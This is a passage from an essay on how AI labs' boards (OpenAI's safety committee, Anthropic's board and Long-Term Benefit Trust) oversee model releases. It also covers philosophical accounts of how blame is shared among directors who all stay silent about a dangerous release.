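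OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision publicly, and neither news report credits the Safety and Security Committee with it. Managers may have decided by themselves, or the committee may have asked for the delay privately. Managers may also have withdrawn the model before its final review because they expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee would have influenced the decision without using its power to halt the release. A count of formal delays, such as Kolter's two, would not include this kind of influence.

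It is therefore a mistake to infer that directors were passive whenever they didn't stop a release, or that the committee was strong whenever OpenAI cancelled one. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it would help to know when the committee first saw the test results and whether managers had already decided by then.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic relies more on an outside body that chooses directors than on a committee known to have the power to halt a release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted this body because being a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself make its directors accountable to the public. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

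Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect only one of the company's five directors, rising to three over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat was vacant.

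The empty seat mattered because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. If the board had voted on a release and the three directors elected by the trust had all opposed it, he and the other two could have approved it. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors would win the same vote four to three if they all agreed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation's board chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority and shareholders choose the rest |
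| Which directors handle safety | A committee of the Foundation's board | A committee of the company's board |
| Known power over releases | The committee can delay or halt them | None published for the committee or the trust |

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit points out, and no published document gives it a veto over releases. Trustees who thought a model was dangerous would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and wait for the new directors to vote. The model could be released before that happened. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but trustees might assume the directors have already examined the danger, while the directors assume the trust would step in if something were badly wrong.

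Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Under Delaware's default rule, a committee of two needs both votes to act. If Anthropic required the committee's approval for a release, either man could block it alone. If the committee could only order a halt, both would have to agree to it. Anthropic hasn't published whether the committee has either power.

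Neither member of Anthropic's committee is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two, Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan and Liddell may therefore have to defer more to managers on technical questions. But Narasimhan has run a drug company and so has experience deciding when a product is safe enough to sell, and trustees with a background in AI safety could advise both men.

The trust's independence also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-sale documents that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, will sit on the board's nominating and governance committee. She will therefore help select some of the people who supervise her, which may leave new directors feeling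 indebted to management. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally decides whether to remove the directors it elected, so those directors can oppose the founders and keep their seats if the trustees support them.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause for that reason if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so both should have had a chance to object. It is not publicly known what the trustees advised or whether any director had doubts. Directors might have approved the change because they sincerely believed that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors, or because they deferred to founders who understood the competition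 better than they did.

The change also means that directors who want a pause now have to speak first. The old pledge required a pause when safeguards were inadequate, unless somebody persuaded the board to break its promise. The new policy allows development to continue in the same situation unless somebody persuades the board to stop it, so a director who has doubts but says nothing now lets the work go on.

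## Whether blame is divided among directors who all stayed silent

Suppose the hypothetical board of five lets the release go ahead and the model injures 100 people. One director admits that she should have objected, but argues that she deserves a fifth of the blame because all five directors kept quiet. This dilution argument assumes that a harm comes with a fixed amount of blame, which is divided among the people responsible.

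If blame were divided equally among silent directors, a lab with five of them could halve each one's blame by adding five more who would also say nothing. The original five would have known the same facts and had the same chances to object, so it is hard to see why they would have done less wrong.

Responsibility for an outcome is different from blame. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that it resulted from what she freely did or failed to do and that she could have foreseen it. How much blame she deserves also depends on her duties and reasons. A director who delays a useful medical model because of worrying test results is responsible for the delay, but she may deserve no blame for it. The dilution argument therefore has to show both that responsibility divides and that blame divides with it.

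### Dividing up a rescue or a killing

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected a similar way of dividing benefits, which he called the share-of-the-total view. In his example, floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A fifth person could either join them or go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people. If he joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, so on this view he should join. Ten people then die needlessly, because the other four would have saved the miners without him.

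Now suppose only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere. His share of the mine rescue is 25 lives, so on this view he should leave. If he does, all 100 miners die. Parfit concluded that people should count the whole difference their choice makes, even when others help produce the result.

A director with a single veto is in the position of the fourth rescuer. Suppose she has enough goodwill to win one dispute this month. She can block the release, which would spare 100 people, or force a change to another product, which would spare 50, and nobody else will do either. If she counts only a fifth of the first harm as her own, she will choose the product change, and 50 more people will be hurt than if she had blocked the release.

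Parfit was discussing what people should do, not how much blame they deserve afterwards. Someone could accept that the director must count all 100 injuries when she decides, and still assign her only a fifth of the blame after the injuries occur. But that person would have to explain why the other four fifths of the harm no longer counts against her.

In his 1985 article "Sharing Responsibility", the philosopher Michael Zimmerman agreed that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but denied that this makes each of them less responsible. Philosophers now call the assumption that it does the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, like a pie.

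Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead. Now suppose that a second assassin's equally deadly bullet hits the man at the same moment. The first assassin has done exactly what he did before, and his shot was again enough to kill, so adding a second assassin doesn't halve his responsibility.

The best argument for dividing responsibility comes from a third version, in which the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Each assassin did only part of what was needed to kill him, so each seems less responsible for the death than a lone killer would be. This argument doesn't assume a fixed total of responsibility. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident, the first assassin's contribution would be just as partial, although nobody would be responsible for the rest.

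Zimmerman rejected this too. Every shooting depends on other conditions, such as there being no wall between the gun and the victim, and he saw no reason why it should matter that one of them is another person's act. A defender of division can reply that people treat the missing wall as background and the second shot as a cause. People do usually talk that way, but this reply makes the size of someone's share of the blame depend on what others take for granted.

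A board on which any director can veto a release resembles the third version, because the release required all five directors to stay silent. Each might therefore be only partly responsible for the injuries. That doesn't mean each deserves only part of the blame, because each is fully responsible for her own failure to object, and her colleagues' silence doesn't make that failure less serious.

### When the release would have happened anyway

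If any one director could have vetoed the release, a director who stayed silent cannot truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. She may say that she expected a colleague to object, but that belief does not change the fact that her own objection would have stopped the release.

Under majority rule, a director on a five-member board who stayed silent can truthfully say that her no vote would have lost four to one. Parfit considered a simpler case, in which two people shoot a man and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter affected whether he died. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

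Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, because a larger group could include uninvolved people. In his example of two gunmen who kill a man, the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire didn't help to kill him.

On the majority-rule board, the smallest group that could have stopped the release has three members. But there are ten such groups, and each director belongs to six of them. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four, and he accepted that his account required a further claim. One natural addition is to include anyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. That would include all five directors but not the secretary who took the minutes.

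This solution is hard to reconcile with the first mine rescue, in which the fifth person earned no credit for participating because the others didn't need him. By the same reasoning, a director's participation in a silence shouldn't count against her if the others' silence was enough. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), an article about Parfit's principle, discusses an objection of this kind by Ben Eggleston. Eggleston thinks Parfit is committed to the view that mere participation can matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view.

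Another of Parfit's principles does not rely on participation alone. It holds that even a person who has done the best she can, given what others do, should have asked whether she belonged to a group that could have done better, and should have persuaded the group to act if she could. By this principle, a director who never looked for allies is at fault because, although she had only one vote, she could have telephoned four people, and that could have changed the result.

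### Two workers and two buttons

*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) describes a case even closer to a silent board. A chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment, so neither can prevent it alone. They have about two seconds and can't contact each other. Both know they are supposed to press the button, but each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

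In a variant, a machine controls the second button and jams. The first worker again keeps reading. Sartorio thinks the first worker is responsible for the explosion when the other worker ignores the button, but only for failing to try when the machine jams.

She argues that if the second worker's failure excused the first, the first worker's failure would equally excuse the second, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened because two people did wrong. A jammed machine does no wrong, so excusing the worker in that case doesn't have this result.

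Sartorio denies that the first worker's inaction caused the explosion in either case. Pressing his button would have been useless both times, and what his inaction caused shouldn't depend on whether a person or a machine failed in the other room. The explosion happened because the two buttons didn't go down together. When two people are at fault, each is responsible for that joint failure and, through it, for the explosion. In the same way, someone who sits still after a concert seems rude because he didn't clap, not because he kept his left hand still.

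Sartorio extends the idea to an election with 100 potential voters. The bad candidate gets 30 votes, the good one gets 20, and 50 people who prefer the good candidate stay at home. No single abstention decides the result, but the good candidate loses because fewer than 11 of those 50 people vote. Sartorio suggests that each of the 50 is responsible for the fact that fewer than 11 of them vote. On the majority-rule board, the corresponding fact is that fewer than three directors objected.

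The argument depends on the other directors having done something wrong. Suppose managers showed four directors faked test results and only the fifth saw the real ones. The four would be blameless, so their approval would be more like the jammed button. If the fifth director couldn't reach them before the vote, Sartorio's argument wouldn't make her responsible for the release. Her responsibility would then depend on her colleagues' conduct, which is hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's view. Sartorio also notes that Parfit seems to have thought it made no moral difference whether another person or a machine was involved.

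In the main example, this dispute matters less because all five directors had doubts and kept quiet. They also had far more time than the workers. If the machine had been stuck for a week and one phone call would have brought a mechanic, the worker who never called couldn't use the jam as an excuse. Likewise, a director who has seen the real test results can show them to the other four, so she can't excuse her silence by saying that her one vote would have changed nothing.

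Majority rule therefore gives a director a good excuse for the release only if she sought allies and failed, or had strong evidence that she would fail. A director who asked all four colleagues, persuaded at most one of them, and voted no has done most of what anyone could expect of her. If a founder and two loyal directors have just rejected the same objection, another attempt may be pointless, though she could still put her reasons in the minutes. Colleagues' calm faces are much weaker evidence that they would refuse than an actual refusal.

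### Measuring how close a director was to being pivotal

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility for an outcome that no single person could have changed. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make her choice pivotal. If her choice was not a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0.

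In their example, a candidate wins an election with 11 voters. If he wins 6–5, any of his six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

The table applies the measure to a board whose five directors all approve a release. For comparison, the last column follows the argument about the hardy victim and divides responsibility equally among the smallest number of directors whose approval is enough.

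| Approvals the release needs | Others who must switch first | Chockler and Halpern's measure | Equal share of the smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (single veto) | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 (majority) | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |

The two methods agree under majority rule but rank the decision rules in opposite orders. Chockler and Halpern's method depends on how close a director was to being able to prevent the release alone, while the other depends on how much of the required approval she supplied. The first seems more relevant to a director's silence, because her job includes stopping harmful decisions. The dilution argument would give her a fifth of the blame in every row.

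The result also depends on what a committee can do. On a safety committee of two, such as Anthropic's, if a release needed both members' approval and both gave it, each would have a degree of 1. If the committee could only order a halt, and both members had to agree to it, each silent member's degree would be 1/2.

A director who signs a unanimous written consent has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the consent, because her refusal would have blocked it. Her degree for the release may be lower. If her four colleagues would have met and approved the release anyway, two of them would have had to change their minds before her vote mattered, so her degree for the release is 1/3.

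### Problems with the measure

On the majority-rule board, if one director votes no and the other four approve, each supporter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If two vote no, it rises to 1 for the remaining three. A silent director's responsibility therefore falls as more colleagues stay silent, which looks rather like the dilution argument.

Comparing two very close votes supports this suspicion. If a motion passes 100–99, each of its 100 supporters has a degree of 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 decision. Many people would still feel that responsibility is more spread out in the larger vote. If the same feeling explains why an 11–0 vote seems to dilute responsibility, people may be reacting to the number of voters, not to how close each was to being pivotal. Some of the measure's appeal would then come from the pie fallacy.

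The degrees aren't shares of a whole either. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 election. Halpern later emphasised in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that they lie between 0 and 1 but don't behave like probabilities. A degree of 1/3 doesn't mean a director deserves a third of the blame, or a third of the punishment that a lone decision-maker would deserve.

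The results also depend on whether the analyst accounts for directors who follow one another. Suppose two of the five directors always copy the founder's vote. If an analyst treats all five votes as independent, the founder's degree of responsibility is 1/3 when everyone approves. If the analyst includes the copying, the founder's degree is 1, because changing his vote would change two others and stop the release. The second description is more informative, but outsiders can rarely be sure which directors would have followed him.

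The same problem affects a director who could have persuaded others. If four colleagues shared her doubts and would have objected once she did, her objection alone would have changed the outcome even under majority rule, so her degree of responsibility is 1 rather than 1/3. For a director who never sought allies, the lower figure depends on the assumption that speaking up would have influenced nobody.

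Chockler and Halpern's measure helps to compare decision rules, but they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. The measure could therefore give the same score to a director who hoped to profit from a dangerous release and one who feared that blocking it would drive the lab's safety staff to a less careful competitor.

### How a false belief about colleagues changes the result

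Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the average of her degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but if each thinks he has a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

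Suppose one of five directors is certain that the model is dangerous but stays silent. She thinks each of the other four has the same chance of objecting, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to stop the release, her silence leads to the release only if nobody else objects, and her responsibility is then 1. If stopping it takes a majority, her responsibility is 1/3 when nobody else objects, 1/2 when one colleague does, and 1 when two do. It is 0 when three or four object, because they stop the release without her.

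| Chance she gives each colleague of objecting | Her blame with a single veto | Her blame if stopping takes three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

If she thought there was only a 30% chance that the model was dangerous, and this didn't affect her view of her colleagues, each figure would be 30% as large.

Pluralistic ignorance seems to raise or lower a director's blame depending on the board's voting rule. Suppose each of her colleagues has a 50% chance of objecting, but she misreads their silence and thinks nobody will. If one objection is enough to block the decision, her mistake raises her degree of blame from 0.06 to 1, because she believes that only she can prevent the harm. Under majority rule, the same mistake lowers it from 0.52 to 0.33, because she believes that an objection would fall further short of a majority.

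When each director has a veto, expecting others to object greatly reduces a director's blame. A director who thinks each colleague is 90% likely to object receives almost no blame, even if all four then stay silent. That may be fair if her colleagues had promised to object, but it seems much too lenient if she only assumed that somebody would.

If the directors face a volunteer's dilemma in which using the veto loses a director a fifth of what she gains from stopping the release, then in the mixed equilibrium she expects a 20% chance that all four colleagues will stay silent. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.2, which happens to be the fifth that the dilution argument gives her. If the loss is only a hundredth of the gain, her degree of blame falls to 0.01. A director who would lose almost nothing by objecting would then receive less blame than one who had much more to lose, which is the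 wrong way round.

Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be judged by the beliefs a person should have had, not only by his actual beliefs. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, and his degree of blame is high given the beliefs he would then have had.

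A director's degree of blame can likewise rise if the calculation uses what she would have learned by asking her colleagues. If a single veto could stop the release, she might have learned that none of them planned to object. If stopping it took a majority, she might have found four people willing to join her. In both cases her own objection would have been enough to stop the release, so her degree of blame would be 1. The formula can show how much those conversations would change the degree, but somebody still has to judge whether she should have had them.

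### How people assign blame in groups

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. This supports the idea that people consider how close someone was to being pivotal, but it doesn't show that they would give a silent director exactly a third of the responsibility under majority rule.

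An election in Walton, Kentucky, shows that blame can also depend on facts other than a person's degree of responsibility. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg recount that Robert McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied for a council seat with 669 votes each. Ten minutes before the polls closed, McDonald's wife had called to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, so her degree of responsibility for the tie is 1. McDonald didn't blame her; she worked nights as a patient care assistant and was finishing her training as a nurse.

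A director has a much stronger duty to take part than a voter does, so being busy would be a weaker excuse for missing a vote. But if the chair had told her that the vote was a formality and that she needn't attend, she might deserve less blame than a colleague who attended and said nothing, even if both could have stopped the release.

The order of votes may also affect whom observers blame. If five directors vote aloud and the first three approve, the third vote settles the matter under majority rule. People may blame the third director most, although the secretary might have called the names alphabetically. The last two directors knew that their votes could no longer change the result, but they could have raised their doubts before the voting began. Mellema (1988), in *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, discusses the order in which people act while trying to separate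 what affects their degree of responsibility from what only seems to.

An experiment could compare these accounts by asking people how much blame one silent director deserves on a board of five or nine, where either any one director can veto a decision or the majority decides. The dilution argument predicts that her share of the blame will fall from a fifth to a ninth under both rules. Chockler and Halpern's measure stays at 1 under the veto rule but falls from 1/3 to 1/5 under majority rule. If people focus only on her failure to object, board size should make no difference. Researchers could also vary whether she had asked her colleagues for support, which should matter most under majority rule.

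Even a clear result would show only how people assign blame, not how much the director deserves. Participants might split a fixed amount of blame among the directors, and repeating the experiment wouldn't make that correct. They might also punish one director heavily to deter others, regardless of what she deserved. Directors' own feelings of responsibility are no better a guide. People in the gambling experiment felt less responsible when they decided in a group, but a director who feels only slightly responsible for a disaster may still deserve more than slight blame.

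### Dividing compensation

Compensation can be divided because the victims' losses limit the total. If the injuries cost $100 million and each of five directors paid the full amount, the victims would receive five times what they had lost. Equal payments of $20 million would cover the loss, but they wouldn't imply that each director deserved only a fifth of the blame, and each could still owe the victims a full apology.

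Parties who share liability don't have to pay equal amounts. *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, a law review article about accidents such as a car hitting a pedestrian, proposes dividing liability by how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident. Suppose managers hid a test result, which raised the chance of injuries by 15 percentage points, and the board failed to ask an obvious question, which raised it by another five. If damages were $100 million, a simple version of this rule would have the managers pay $75 million and the board $25 million.

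The rule is harder to apply among directors who each have a veto. If the other four stay silent, any one director's silence raises the chance of the release from zero to 100%. Each director would therefore appear to owe the board's full $25 million, and a court would need another rule, such as equal division, to avoid collecting it five times. If four of the directors had no money, the court might make the fifth pay the entire $25 million, but their inability to pay wouldn't make her any more to blame.

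## Whether group pressure and misreading others excuse a director

One of the five silent directors might accept that her colleagues' silence doesn't reduce her own blame but still argue that psychology excuses her. She could say that people in groups often fail to act, and that almost anyone in her position would have kept quiet too.

Group pressure and misreading others could explain a director's conduct without excusing her. Levy, writing on criminal responsibility, notes that many people say "It's an explanation, not an excuse" but few understand it. "I was tired" may correctly explain why somebody shouted at a colleague and still be a poor excuse. An excuse also has to show that it would be unfair to expect the person to have done better. If the expectation was fair but unusually demanding, the explanation reduces the person's blame but doesn't remove it.

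### How strongly ordinary settings affect people

Situationist psychologists and philosophers argue that people's behaviour depends on their surroundings far more than most of us suppose. Brink's *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* reviews their best-known evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same obviously wrong answer. Participants answered wrongly 32% of the time, and three quarters did so at least once. Without the actors, only one person in 35 ever made a mistake. In another experiment, trainee ministers on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they were early, 63% helped him, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

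*Responsibility and Situationism* (Warmke, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants heard a crash next door and a woman crying that she couldn't move her foot. Seventy percent of those sitting alone helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with an actor who did nothing.

The philosopher John Doris concludes from such results that few people show traits such as compassion consistently across settings. If he is right, a director who speaks up on another board may be no braver than the five who kept quiet. This should make outsiders slower to feel superior to the five, but it doesn't excuse them, because an act can be wrong even if most people would do it. A driver who speeds on an empty road still chooses to speed, even if nine in ten drivers would do the same.

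Dana Nelkin raises a more serious worry in *Freedom, responsibility and the challenge of situationism* (2005). People often act for bad reasons, but the participants in these experiments seem "stuck" doing so. She thinks the results should make us wonder whether people regularly act with the capacities that responsibility requires. A director would have an excuse if the meeting had left her unable to act on her doubt.

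### Capacity and fair opportunity

Brink replies that people are responsible for a wrong if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. They must have been able to recognise the reasons against it and act on them, which he calls normative competence. They must also have had situational control, meaning that no threat or desperate circumstance left them without a reasonable alternative. Competence comes in degrees, so someone with impaired competence may have a partial excuse.

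The situationists' experiments rarely put participants' situational control in doubt. Milgram's experimenter told people to continue but didn't threaten them, and they could have walked out. A founder who says he is counting on the board's support has not coerced anyone either.

As for competence, Brink distinguishes what people do from what they are able to do, as when a golfer misses an easy putt he could have made. When Milgram let participants choose the strength of the shocks themselves, 95% refused to go beyond the point where the learner protested. These were different people from those who obeyed, but Brink takes them as evidence of what ordinary people can do. He concludes that the obedient participants were probably able to refuse but failed to.

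Warmke mostly agrees, but admits it is hard to tell an unused ability from a damaged one. He imagines someone secretly giving him a drug that makes him much less attentive for half an hour. He still has his usual abilities in the ordinary sense, yet the drug seems to excuse him for missing something. If a boardroom affects directors similarly, their intact abilities may not settle how much blame they deserve.

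Philosophers also disagree about which circumstances to use as a test. Suppose the director told her husband that evening that the model wasn't ready. So she can express a doubt at home, but perhaps not in front of four calm colleagues and a confident founder. Sartorio objects that Brink's approach needs a principled way to decide which features of a situation to hold fixed. According to Warmke, Manuel Vargas would look at how the person responds in similar situations. On that view, better evidence would be whether she had ever disagreed with the founder at a meeting where everyone else looked satisfied. In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013), Vargas argues that the situationist threat is real and that we can largely meet it, but only by giving up some familiar assumptions about how responsible people act.

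Even on Vargas's stricter test, most directors had a fair opportunity to object, because they could do it outside the meeting. A director who freezes in front of the founder can write to the chair the next morning, send the safety team a list of questions or ask a lawyer what her powers are. She has weeks to act, far longer than the few seconds the trainee ministers had as they walked past the doorway.

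Brink's discussion of soldiers gives an example of a stronger excuse. Doris and Dominic Murphy argue that the pressures of war excuse a wide range of crimes. They count diffusion of responsibility among these pressures, along with noise, exhaustion and the deaths of comrades. Brink accepts a full or partial excuse for some wrongs in the heat of battle, where soldiers decide in an instant. He doubts that this excuse extends to guards who abuse prisoners far from the fighting, and says that even in battle, orders don't excuse an obvious crime such as executing prisoners.

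A scheduled vote on a model release is very different from a battle. An emergency meeting at midnight, after a competitor's surprise launch, would be a little closer to one, but a director who can't think clearly then can usually ask to wait until morning.

Warmke suggests that we should perhaps blame people less harshly, knowing how easily irrelevant features of a situation affect them, even though this doesn't show that they were unfree. That seems right for directors. Group pressure alone will seldom excuse a director, but it can lessen her blame, by an amount that depends on why she stayed silent.

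### Leaving the objection to a colleague

A director who says "I thought somebody else would object" may have had good reason to think so. Suppose the head of the safety committee promised on Monday to raise a failed test at Thursday's meeting. The director can reasonably leave it to him until then. But if the meeting is ending and he hasn't mentioned the test, his promise no longer excuses her silence.

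Many people affected by diffusion of responsibility feel less responsible without believing that someone else will act. That feeling isn't evidence that a colleague will act, so it explains a director's silence but doesn't excuse it. The students on the intercom had a better defence because they couldn't ask the other listeners.

How carefully a director should check that a colleague will act depends on what would happen if she were wrong. Being 95% sure would be enough for a minor question, such as who booked a meeting room. But suppose she knows the model will injure 100 people if released, and is 95% sure that a colleague will veto it. The 5% chance that he won't means five expected injuries, which a ten-minute phone call might prevent.

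When stopping a release takes the votes of three of five directors, a director who stays silent because she expects a colleague to object has a weak excuse, even if she is right. The colleague cannot stop the release alone, so the colleague's objection gives her a reason to speak.

A board can create a good part of this excuse. If it gave safety to a committee and the chair told the other directors not to duplicate the committee's work, a director who left safety to the committee deserves less blame than one who did so by habit, and the chair deserves more blame for giving that instruction.

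### Not knowing that colleagues had doubts

Blame may depend on more than competence and control. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) argues that Brink's theory doesn't account for people who don't know they are acting wrongly. A director with ample ability and time can still be mistaken about something important.

Philosophers use the term "epistemic condition" for what a person must have known to be morally responsible for an act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly everyone who works on this condition treats blame as a fitting response to what somebody did, not as a way to produce good results. On this view, even if blaming ignorant directors might make future directors more curious, that wouldn't show that the ignorant ones deserved blame.

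The main dispute is over culpable ignorance, meaning not knowing something that one should have found out. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that it is rarer than people think. Suppose a director kept quiet because she wrongly believed her four colleagues were satisfied, and therefore thought silence was the right course. On their view, she is to blame for the silence only if she is to blame for the mistake, and she is to blame for the mistake only if she did something wrong earlier, such as failing to ask. But if it never occurred to her that she should ask, she was ignorant then too, and the same question arises about that ignorance. They conclude that she is to blame only if at some point she did what she knew she shouldn't.

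Rosen concludes that such moments are so hard to identify that we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone who acted from ignorance. Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame less often than we usually think.

George Sher and William FitzPatrick deny that blame must trace back to an act the person knew was wrong. Sher holds that a person can be responsible for failing to notice something if she fell below a standard that applied to her and the lapse came from her own attitudes and traits. FitzPatrick considers whether she could reasonably have been expected to correct her mistake, given her abilities and opportunities. If she failed to do so because she was lazy, arrogant or incurious, she can be to blame even though she never realised she was doing wrong.

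This dispute bears on only some cases of pluralistic ignorance. A director who misreads her colleagues doesn't know about their doubts, but she still knows her own. If she thinks "I ought to say something, but I'd be the only one" and stays silent, she is knowingly doing what she believes is wrong, and Rosen and Zimmerman's argument would not excuse her. It would excuse only a director whose mistake about her colleagues convinced her that she had nothing worth saying.

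Under FitzPatrick's approach, whether that director is excused depends on how easily she could have learned what the others thought. This would usually have been very easy, because she could have phoned the four of them and asked, "Would you delay this?" In her favour, she may have been so sure of their views that it never occurred to her to ask. But part of a director's job is to find things out, so failing to think of an obvious question is a failure at her job, which it wasn't for a student on an intercom.

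A director has a much better excuse if she asked her colleagues and got false answers. When two colleagues tell her privately that they have no concerns, she can reasonably believe them without cross-examining them, unless she has some sign that they are hiding something.

Rosen and Zimmerman's view awkwardly implies that a director who knows she should call her colleagues but puts it off would deserve blame, while one who never wonders about anything might deserve none. They could reply that the incurious director is bad at her job, which is a reason to replace her but not to blame her. This would be convincing if nobody had explained the job to her, but most directors accepted it knowing that it involved asking questions. Many must also remember a moment when they knew they should read a report or make a call and didn't. Even Rosen and Zimmerman could trace some blame back to such a moment,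 although skipping one report may seem a small wrong next to 100 injuries.

FitzPatrick's account therefore suits directors better. Under it, their role and opportunities bear directly on whether they are to blame, and we don't need to find a past act of conscious neglect.

### Trusting the founder

Deference excuses a director if the person she trusted was a suitable source on the question. A founder may know better than anyone why his lab chose a certain design, but the engineer who ran a test is a better source on whether it failed because of a faulty script. A director who accepts the founder's word that the script was at fault, when she could have asked the engineer, has only a partial excuse.

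A director has to judge some questions herself because no expert can settle them for her. Suppose the founder honestly tells the board that the model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that this is acceptable. She may have to rely on him for the figure. But he has no special knowledge about whether a lab should impose a 2% risk on people who never agreed to it, and a board exists to make that kind of decision. If she leaves that decision to him as well, she can't say she was deferring to expertise.

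A director's excuse also depends on why she trusts a colleague. If she trusts him because it makes meetings pleasant, her excuse is weaker than if she had checked his record. This holds even if his record is good, because she would have trusted him if it had been bad.

Obedience can also change which facts she considers relevant. Warmke suggests that some of Milgram's participants may have seen that the learner was in pain without treating it as a reason to stop. A loyal director might similarly notice a bad test result and think only about how to help the founder present it. This is closer to a lost capacity than ordinary trust is. But if the same result at a rival lab would have alarmed her, she can evidently recognise the reason, and her loyalty to the founder reduces her blame very little.

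### What makes a silence worse

A director's role and expertise can increase her blame. She joined the board voluntarily, and the company may pay her to serve. If she is the only machine-learning researcher on the board, she is also better able than the others to recognise the danger, and they are likely to follow her. If she sees a flaw in the safety tests and says nothing, she is more to blame than a banker who understandably misses it, because she knew about the flaw.

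The researcher's silence is also evidence to everyone else. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that she has doubts, and knows that she voices her doubts 80% of the time and never invents them. If she says nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 17%. If she voiced only 20% of her doubts, he should lower it only to about 44%. A director who keeps quiet about her doubts therefore misleads the others more if she is known for speaking frankly.

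A director who keeps her doubts to herself may not intend to mislead anyone. People are entitled to keep some opinions private, as passengers on a train do, but directors meet to share what they think about the company's decisions. Her colleagues are therefore entitled to read something into her silence, and she knows they will. If she also nods along, or answers "fine" when the chair looks at her, she has actively deceived them.

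On the hypothetical board, each of the five directors is misled by the other four's silence, and her own silence is part of what misleads them. She can fairly complain that her colleagues hid their doubts, but they can fairly complain that she hid hers, and neither complaint cancels the other.

A director who stays silent is more to blame if she did so because she stood to benefit. If her shares would double in value on the release, and she would have objected had she owned none, she has put her own money ahead of other people's safety. If she owned the same shares but kept quiet because she misread her colleagues, she isn't clearly more to blame than a director with no shares, though outsiders will have trouble believing that was her reason. She could have made her motives easier to trust by telling the board about her conflict of interest beforehand.

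An earlier warning about group pressure can also make a director more blameworthy. In Warmke's example, the drug excuses the man partly because he doesn't know he has taken it. If he knew, he could ask a friend to take over anything that needed close attention. A director who has learned that boards misread silence can likewise ask for a private poll or write her view down before the meeting.

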